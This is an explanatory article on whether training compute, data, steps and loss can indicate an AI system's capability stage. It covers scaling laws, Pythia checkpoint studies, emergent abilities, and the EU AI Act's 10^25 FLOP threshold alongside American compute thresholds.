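# Measuring AI capability stages without relying on training compute or steps

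## Compute, data, steps, loss and capability: the terms explained

A capability stage is a range of AI ability with a stated condition for entry and a place in an ordered series of stages. Companies, regulators and independent testers use these stages to decide when a system needs closer evaluation, stronger security or new rules. Capability here means what a system can do when people prompt it properly, give it suitable tools and test it carefully. Measuring capability is slow and can't begin until there is a system to test. The inputs to training are much easier to count: the computation and text a developer used, and the number of times it adjusted the model. Much research on AI progress therefore starts from inputs, as do some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 operations.

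Suppose two developers each disclose exactly what went into a language model. The first model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The second has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens. Can an outsider tell from these figures which model is more capable, and what stage each has reached?

### From text to a working model

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio varies between tokenizers.

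Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out more or less random, so the first predictions are useless. To train the model, the developer feeds in a batch of text, calculates how far off the predictions were and in which direction each parameter should move to reduce the error, and then moves all of them slightly. Each such update is a training step, and training repeats it many times. In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens per step, and they usually took 250,000 steps.

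Developers call this process pretraining when the data is a very large, general body of text and the only task is to predict the next token. A model that has only been pretrained can continue a document, but it will not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards or penalises the model's outputs.

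Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the compute for fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on example answers at roughly 1% of its pretraining compute. They give a post-training share of about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

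Each use of a trained model also takes computation, called inference compute. It grows with the length of the answer, including any intermediate reasoning the model writes before it replies.

### Loss

During pretraining, developers track progress by measuring the model's loss on text it has not trained on. They record the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one seventh would have a loss of 1.95. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, where perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training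 a compressor, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent.

Loss is averaged over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a model's total loss on a word is 3, its loss per token is 3 when the tokenizer keeps the word whole and 1.5 when it splits the word in two, though the model predicts the word equally well in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues warned that, for this reason, some of the constants in their equations have no fundamental meaning. Comparing losses between models from different companies requires a correction that is usually unnecessary for models from the same company.

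### Counting operations and steps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many, another 4N. Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate, and researchers at DeepMind later checked it against a more detailed count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

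For the 70-billion-parameter model, 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) gives 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. For the 280-billion-parameter model, 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (350 × 10^9) also gives 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model is four times as large but was trained on a quarter of the data, so an outsider who knows only the training compute cannot tell the two apart.

The two models do differ in how much compute they need to run. A finished model only has to make predictions, which takes about 2N operations per token (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*). A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP from the smaller model and 5.6 × 10^14 from the larger one. With the same inference compute, the smaller model could write four times as much reasoning or make four attempts at a problem instead of one.

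The number of steps is an even less reliable guide to capability than compute. If B is the number of tokens in a batch and S the number of steps, then D = B × S. At 1.5 million tokens per batch, 1.4 trillion tokens take about 933,000 steps. Doubling the batch to 3 million tokens halves the step count to about 467,000, although the data and compute stay the same. The two example models can differ even more. With batches of 3 million tokens, the 280-billion-parameter model takes about 117,000 steps to train on its 350 billion tokens, one eighth of the 933,000 that the smaller model needs at half that batch size.

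Batch size affects how many steps a model needs to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues describe a critical batch size, which was about 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training for the largest models they could train. Doubling a batch well below this size nearly halves the number of steps, while doubling one well above it saves few steps and mostly adds compute. A developer can therefore choose the step count, within limits, to suit its hardware.

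### The Chinchilla law

Developers need to know how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow, and they recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

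"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) traces part of its disagreement with "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) to how the size of each update changes during training. Developers normally shrink the updates as a run nears its end, which improves the final loss. The 2020 study used one fixed schedule for all its models, so readings from partway through a run showed a higher loss than a properly finished short run would have. As a result, the study underestimated how useful smaller amounts of data were.

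Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, widely known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted pretraining loss. E is the part that no model could remove, because human text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens (this B is a constant and has nothing to do with batch size). The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the example pair they give the following:

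| | 70 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 350 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1.25 |
| Training compute | 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.241 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.98 |

The larger model's size lowers its loss a little, but its shortage of data raises the loss by more. The small difference in loss between the two models means that the smaller one gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14.4%, against 13.8% for the larger one.

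DeepMind trained two real models that closely match this pair. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens (the example uses 350 billion to make the compute exactly equal). Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and used about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, so a small difference in predicted loss went with a sizeable difference in test scores. The comparison is imperfect because the team also switched to a better training algorithm for Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

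Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more data than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants by recovering 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and refitting the formula. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original values fitted the data poorly because the paper had rounded them too heavily and because, as the original team confirmed, the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. With the new constants, the predicted losses for the example are about 1.97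 and 1.99. The smaller model still has the lower predicted loss, but the gap shrinks by more than half.

The form of the equation has drawn criticism too. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show that adding the two penalties produces errors of several percent when model size and data are badly out of balance, as in a model with 1.25 tokens per parameter. Errors of that size could exceed the gap between 1.94 and 1.98, which is about 2% of the loss. They instead raise the sum of the penalties to a power, which adds one more constant to fit. On their own set of training runs, this cut the error for the largest held-out models from about 5.2% to 0.7%, though on another set the gain in that range was slight. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the original team's methods, which finds the best model size by fitting a curve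 through the losses of models with equal compute.

These uncertainties matter most in extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 across equally good fits. Anyone who predicts a future model's loss from a single fitted curve is therefore relying on one of several curves that fit the existing data equally well.

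### What a scaling law does not predict

Even a perfectly fitted scaling law predicts only the loss, and only for the same kind of model trained on the same mix of data with the same tokenizer and training procedure. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, so a formula fitted to the methods of 2022 will overstate the compute a later developer needs.

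The loss also doesn't translate directly into a named ability such as solving equations or repairing software. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Forecasters often predict test scores in two stages, first predicting the loss from the inputs and then converting it into a score with an S-shaped curve. This conversion can fail. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list cases where scores level off while the loss keeps improving, and benchmarks where larger models do worse than smaller ones.

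Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

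Compute still gives some information about a model's abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects results for thousands of models on six benchmarks. Scores varied widely among models with similar pretraining compute, so the paper estimates a ceiling for each level of compute rather than each model's score. The ceiling is the score that 98% of post-trained models at that level would not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. On four of the benchmarks, a ceiling fitted to models from one period also fit models from the next period well. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so the same compute allowed higher scores over time. When two models are compared, the ceiling indicates what each might achieve with good post-training, but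 either could score well below it.

### Three uses of a measure

Whether compute or loss is a good enough measure depends on its purpose. One purpose is forecasting before training, when a developer about to commit a large budget has no model to test and must base its estimate on inputs alone. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fitted curves this way to choose Chinchilla's size. The forecast can be rough, because the developer can later check it against the finished model.

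Regulators have a different need. They cannot examine every model in depth, so they want an easily measured signal for choosing which ones to examine. Flagging a harmless model leads to an unnecessary evaluation, but a dangerous model that isn't flagged may never be examined unless the regulator has another way to bring it in. Erben and colleagues consider training compute suitable for this because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but advise against using it to track particular levels of capability over time. Loss might serve a similar purpose. Pachocki has proposed shared limits on development based partly on loss, and Kaplan has replied with several objections.

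Declaring that a system has reached a stage is a stronger claim than either of these. It is about what the system can do now, so the evidence has to come from the system's performance. If the entry condition is that a system can carry out a week-long research project, a model could meet it with much less training compute than a 10^26 FLOP model that fails. An input such as training compute might justify running the test early, but the test result is still needed.

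### Three meanings of time

Descriptions of AI progress also use "time" for largely unrelated quantities. One is training duration, which is how long a run takes on the developer's machines, typically weeks or months. It depends on the hardware as much as on the model. A cluster that sustains 10^17 operations per second would need about 68 days to train either model in the example, while one twice as fast would produce the same result in 34.

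Most charts of AI progress plot it against calendar date. For instance, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the best score on the group's capabilities index across successive years and finds that it rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. Such a trend describes the field as a whole, with its growing budgets, better methods and new entrants, so it does not establish that any particular system released in a given month has a given ability.

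The third quantity, hours of human work, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The evaluation group METR uses this unit for its time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with an eight-hour time horizon may finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes, and its training may have taken three months, but only the eight-hour figure describes how demanding a task it can complete.

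## Do training steps track ability within a single training run?

Step counts should track ability best when a developer compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The tokenizer, data and number of parameters stay the same throughout, and the batch size usually does too. When it does, tokens and training compute grow in proportion to steps. Later checkpoints are usually more capable on average across many tests. But individual abilities appear at steps that are hard to predict, and some later fade. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can also acquire the same ability at quite different steps.

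### Checkpoint studies

The best-known public set of checkpoints is EleutherAI's *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers saved each model before training, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. They also trained a second set of eight models on the same data with near-duplicate documents removed. OLMo, which *Logic Before Language* (2026) lists alongside Pythia, is another series with closely spaced checkpoints.

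Pythia models share a batch size and data order, so at any given step they have all been trained on the same data. Their abilities still differ widely. At step 143,000, the 70-million-parameter model scored 18.5% on LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests predicting the last word of a passage, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 70.5%. The larger model had used about 170 times as much compute by that step.

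Abilities are also uneven within one run. At its last step, the 12-billion-parameter model correctly answered 90% of the science questions in the SciQ benchmark but only 22% of the logic questions in LogiQA, where random guessing among four options would score 25% on average. After about step 65,000, accuracy on trivia and arithmetic began to depend on how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

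Some scores fell as training went on. The LAMBADA results below come from two points in the same runs, 50,000 steps apart:

| Parameters | Original data, step 93,000 | Original data, step 143,000 | Deduplicated data, step 93,000 | Deduplicated data, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 21.4% | 18.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| 160 million | 36.8% | 32.8% | 39.8% | 34.2% |
| 410 million | 50.0% | 51.6% | 52.9% | 52.4% |
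| 12 billion | 68.4% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

The two smallest models got worse over the last third of training while the largest improved. Repeated text can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on the original data never finished a first pass through it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of runs. Average accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. The paper connects this drop to earlier work on a bottleneck in small models, which represent each token with too few numbers to choose well among a very large vocabulary. Whatever the cause, a stage label based on steps completed would rank the 160-million-parameter model higher at the end of its run than earlier, even though it had become clearly worse at this task.

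### Induction heads

One early ability has an unusually well-documented starting point. A language model contains many attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw on when processing the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If an unusual surname has already appeared in a text, an induction head helps the model complete it from its first syllable. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the previous token to each token, and the second uses this information to find where to copy from.

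Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models throughout training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference in loss was under 0.15. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was the first 1–2% of training.

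This change was big enough to leave a small bump in the loss curve, the only break in its steadily flattening decline. Most changes would be too small to leave one. Olsson and colleagues point out that the arrival of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. Some individual predictions also got worse. In a passage where the same surname had followed "Mrs" twice, the models were more confident after the change that it would do so again, but a different name appeared.

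Whether and when the jump occurred depended on the model's architecture. One-layer models never showed it. When the team changed the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models, removing induction heads also reduced the ability. For large models, the evidence that these heads are responsible is mostly correlational and comes from as few as 15 points in training.

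The Pythia checkpoints show the same jump. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the induction score, which measures how strongly a model's best head attends to the right earlier token, was 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens (step 512) and 0.93 at the next stage examined. The 70-million-parameter model then lost much of this ability, and its score fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens (around step 32,000).

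The same work originally dated the jump to the point where a score reached half of that run's own maximum. An outlier late in one series of checkpoints broke this rule, so the work switched to fixed thresholds. A capability stage also needs a fixed threshold, because otherwise something that happened to a model later could change the date on which it entered the stage.

### Grokking

In some small networks, the delay between training and ability is far longer. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it showed very little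 ability before step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could memorise but not divide. The loss on the test equations would not have helped, because it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling.

The length of the delay depends on the set-up. On another task, where the network learned from 25–30% of the equations, each percentage point removed from that share lengthened the median time to 99% accuracy by 40–50%, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. Power and colleagues also left weight decay out of the division example to emphasise the delay. Weight decay is a standard technique for keeping parameters small, and it made generalisation much easier elsewhere in their experiments. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the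 delay to the overall size of the network's parameters. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

Grokking is weak evidence about large language models. In a million steps with batches of 512 equations, the division network goes through its training set more than 100,000 times, whereas a Pythia model is trained on most of its text only once or twice. The experiment does show that a test score can stay flat for a long time and still improve with further training.

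### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Sudden jumps also appear in comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. This argument applies equally to checkpoints of a single model.

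Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In an imaginary run where p rises by ten percentage points every 10,000 steps, the scores would be:

| Step | Each token right | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
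| 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 40,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

The model improves at a constant rate, but its expected score on a 100-question test is less than one correct answer at step 20,000 and about 35 at step 50,000. With 99% accuracy per token, it would get 90% of whole answers right. Schaeffer's team demonstrated the effect on addition problems. Quanta Magazine reported that when the team measured how much of the digit sequence was correct, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

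Someone who tracks the per-token score can forecast the jump. The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. If a system must add numbers correctly to enter a stage, the whole-answer score is the relevant one.

The scoring rule does not explain every jump either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data with the same tokenizer and architecture. They compared test scores with pretraining loss instead of steps or size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, regardless of size or training length. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which include MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the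 loss fell to about 2.2.

MMLU questions are multiple choice, so a model doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. Du and colleagues also found that the threshold remained when they rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option and the squared error of its probabilities.

Loss is a better guide to ability than steps here because models of different sizes need very different amounts of training to reach the same loss. Using the published constants of the Chinchilla law, a 1.5-billion-parameter model would need about 660 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.2, and a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 56 billion. At equal batch sizes, the smaller model would take almost twelve times as many steps. These figures are only illustrative because Du and colleagues used different data and a different tokenizer.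 For the same reason, their threshold of 2.2 would not apply to another company's model.

### Differences between random seeds

The seed is a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. To find out how much the seed matters, van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Including the original runs, this gave them 50 runs of 143,000 steps each.

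On average, the runs were very similar. Models of every size began to do better than random guessing at around step 1,000, and final accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs of the largest model, both of which had sudden loss spikes. The runs agreed less on individual answers, with agreement between runs of the same size at about 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this means two runs choose the same option about five times in eight.

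Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined single abilities in ten Pythia runs at each of the same five sizes. In one task, the model sees a sequence that then starts to repeat, and it must predict the next item. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million had learned to do this by the end of training, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The step at which the ability appeared varied from seed to seed, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

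The probability the model gave to the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The ten-token effect can't explain the jump, since the answer is one token and probability is continuous. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint evidently already had much of what it needed, and the attention patterns were the bottleneck.

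Average scores can be regular even though single abilities are erratic, because a benchmark averages over many questions. If the score on each question jumps at a different step, the average will rise smoothly. A model could therefore acquire a particular ability, possibly a dangerous one, within 1,000 steps while its benchmark curve stays smooth.

Training was mostly stable across seeds, so runs of the same size will usually have similar losses at the same step. Neither loss nor step count is therefore enough to tell which of these runs can continue the sequence.

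### Phases in a model's internal structure

Some researchers look for stages in the model's internal workings instead of its answers. *Logic Before Language* describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that divides pretraining into a warm-up phase, an "entropy-seeking" phase and a "compression-seeking" phase. The study identifies these phases from the geometry of the model's internal representations, including an estimate of how many independent dimensions they use.

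Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers at successive checkpoints to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the model's internal state, and measured how far each classifier had to change from one checkpoint to the next. The amount of change grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then declined until the end of training.

All five model sizes followed nearly the same course. The 14-million-parameter model went through the same phases as the 410-million-parameter model, at about the same steps, but ended up much weaker. This similarity is convenient for monitoring a run but a serious drawback in a capability scale. A model's internal phase indicates how its learning is proceeding, but ranking that model against another requires a separate test.

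Internal measurements are more promising as an early warning of one specific ability. In the Pythia runs, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also tracked the supporting head that passes on information about the previous token. At step 512, when the induction score was still near zero, this head's score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline. The same order held in seven public series of checkpoints from three model families. The method worked because researchers already knew how induction heads operate and which component to watch, but they have no comparable account of how a model repairs software or plans an experiment.

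### Steps in reinforcement learning

A pretraining step in Pythia always covers the same number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, each step uses answers the model writes, which vary in length and often get longer as training proceeds, so one step can take much more compute than another.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on automatically generated logic puzzles, in which it had to find the one statement that follows from a list of facts and rules. Each update used 256 puzzles with eight answers to each, and an answer could run to 8,192 tokens. The team varied the depth of the proof, D, and counted the steps, T, until the model solved 90% of new puzzles. The results fitted a power law, T ∝ D^γ. When they measured training effort in FLOP instead, the law still held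 but the exponent γ changed:

| Type of puzzle | γ in steps | Doubling the depth multiplies steps by | γ in FLOP | Doubling the depth multiplies FLOP by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 | 1.44 | 2.7 |
| Rules with "and", "not", "or" and "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 | 3.12 | 8.7 |

Deeper puzzles take more text to state and lead the model to write longer answers, so the number of training steps understates how fast the required compute grows. Wang and colleagues still prefer steps as their main measure because they want to know how quickly the model learns, separately from how long its answers are. This is reasonable within their experiment, where the batch size and training recipe stay fixed.

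The model's ability after a given number of steps depended on the puzzles and on how the team presented them. The model took 80 steps to master if-then puzzles of depth 96, but 98 steps to master the richest kind at depth 8. For one type of puzzle, γ was 1.33 when the team started with shallow proofs and gradually made them deeper, and 2.36 when they used only the deepest ones.

The gains on other tests were just as uneven. Before this training, the model averaged 49.4% on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. After about 100 steps, the average had risen by 2.3 points with if-then puzzles and by 6.3 points with the richest puzzles. It then levelled off at around 52% with if-then puzzles but kept climbing with the richest, reaching 60.1% at step 414. By then, the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had doubled from 21.7% to 43.8%.

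Within one run, the step count is useful for ordering checkpoints and deciding when to test them. The Pythia results support testing often in the first few thousand steps, when several abilities appear in quick succession, and continuing to test near the end, when a small model may be getting worse. Using a step count such as "step 1,000" to predict when an ability will appear in a different run is much riskier. The developer would have to match the batch size, model size, architecture, data and training method, and the experiments with different seeds suggest that the timing of any single ability would remain uncertain even then.

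## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

Developers can roughly compare the total operations they use in training, even when different batch sizes make their step counts incomparable. The European Union's AI Act uses that total in a legal test. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them under Article 51(2) if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

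By the 6ND formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach 10^25 operations at about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about one seventeenth of that compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

### How the presumption works

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company can use the same notification to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the company's extra duties end when it is informed. If the Commission disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. These duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious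 incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

This presumption is hard to rebut when a company first notifies the Commission. Erben and colleagues suggest that the company should do so once it has committed its hardware, shortly before pretraining starts. There is no model to test at that point, so the company can do little more than compare its planned design with existing models.

A model below 10^25 FLOP is not automatically in the clear. The Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. In the Act as adopted in 2024, these criteria are:

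- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure how well a model performs. The others describe its inputs, its design or its popularity.

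### The 2025 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a second, lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which must be settled before systemic risk is considered. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but chose compute because the Commission could not draw up a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform and wanted a test that small companies could apply easily.

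Evidence about a model's performance can override the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with less compute is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that amount of compute, more than 800 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The figure therefore fits small models with very long training runs.

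Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If another company had done R1's post-training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under this limit, even though the post-training turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

### Changes in 2026, and the American thresholds

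On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI had come into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments mainly consist of later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices and simplifications. The compute threshold appears to be unchanged, because a version of Article 51 posted by *AI Act Documents* still gave 10^25 operations after the amendments.

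The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

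American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The law's heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as compute, applying only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

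### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argue that better measures of risk arrive too late or cost too much to serve as a first filter. Capability tests need a finished model, and user numbers are available only after release.

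Compute is available earlier, and outsiders can check it without knowing the model's design. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, which Erben and colleagues put at 20–60% for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, they would have passed 10^25 operations in about 18 days and reached the model's total of 3.8 × 10^25 in about 67 days.

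A regulator can compare this estimate with the one from the 6ND formula. In a sample of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both and taking their geometric mean. A very large gap, such as a factor of ten, would suggest that the company had left something out. A company could still falsify both figures so that they agree. Cloud providers hold independent records of how customers use their chips, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU has no clear legal power to demand those records.

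Heim and Koessler also value compute because it tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares smaller developers. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, because less wealthy developers can reach a fixed threshold without increasing their budgets. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and another that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the same amount would cost under $4 million two years later.

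### What to include in the total

The Act refers to "cumulative" computation but does not fully specify what to include. Recital 111, in the explanatory text before the articles, mentions pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model.

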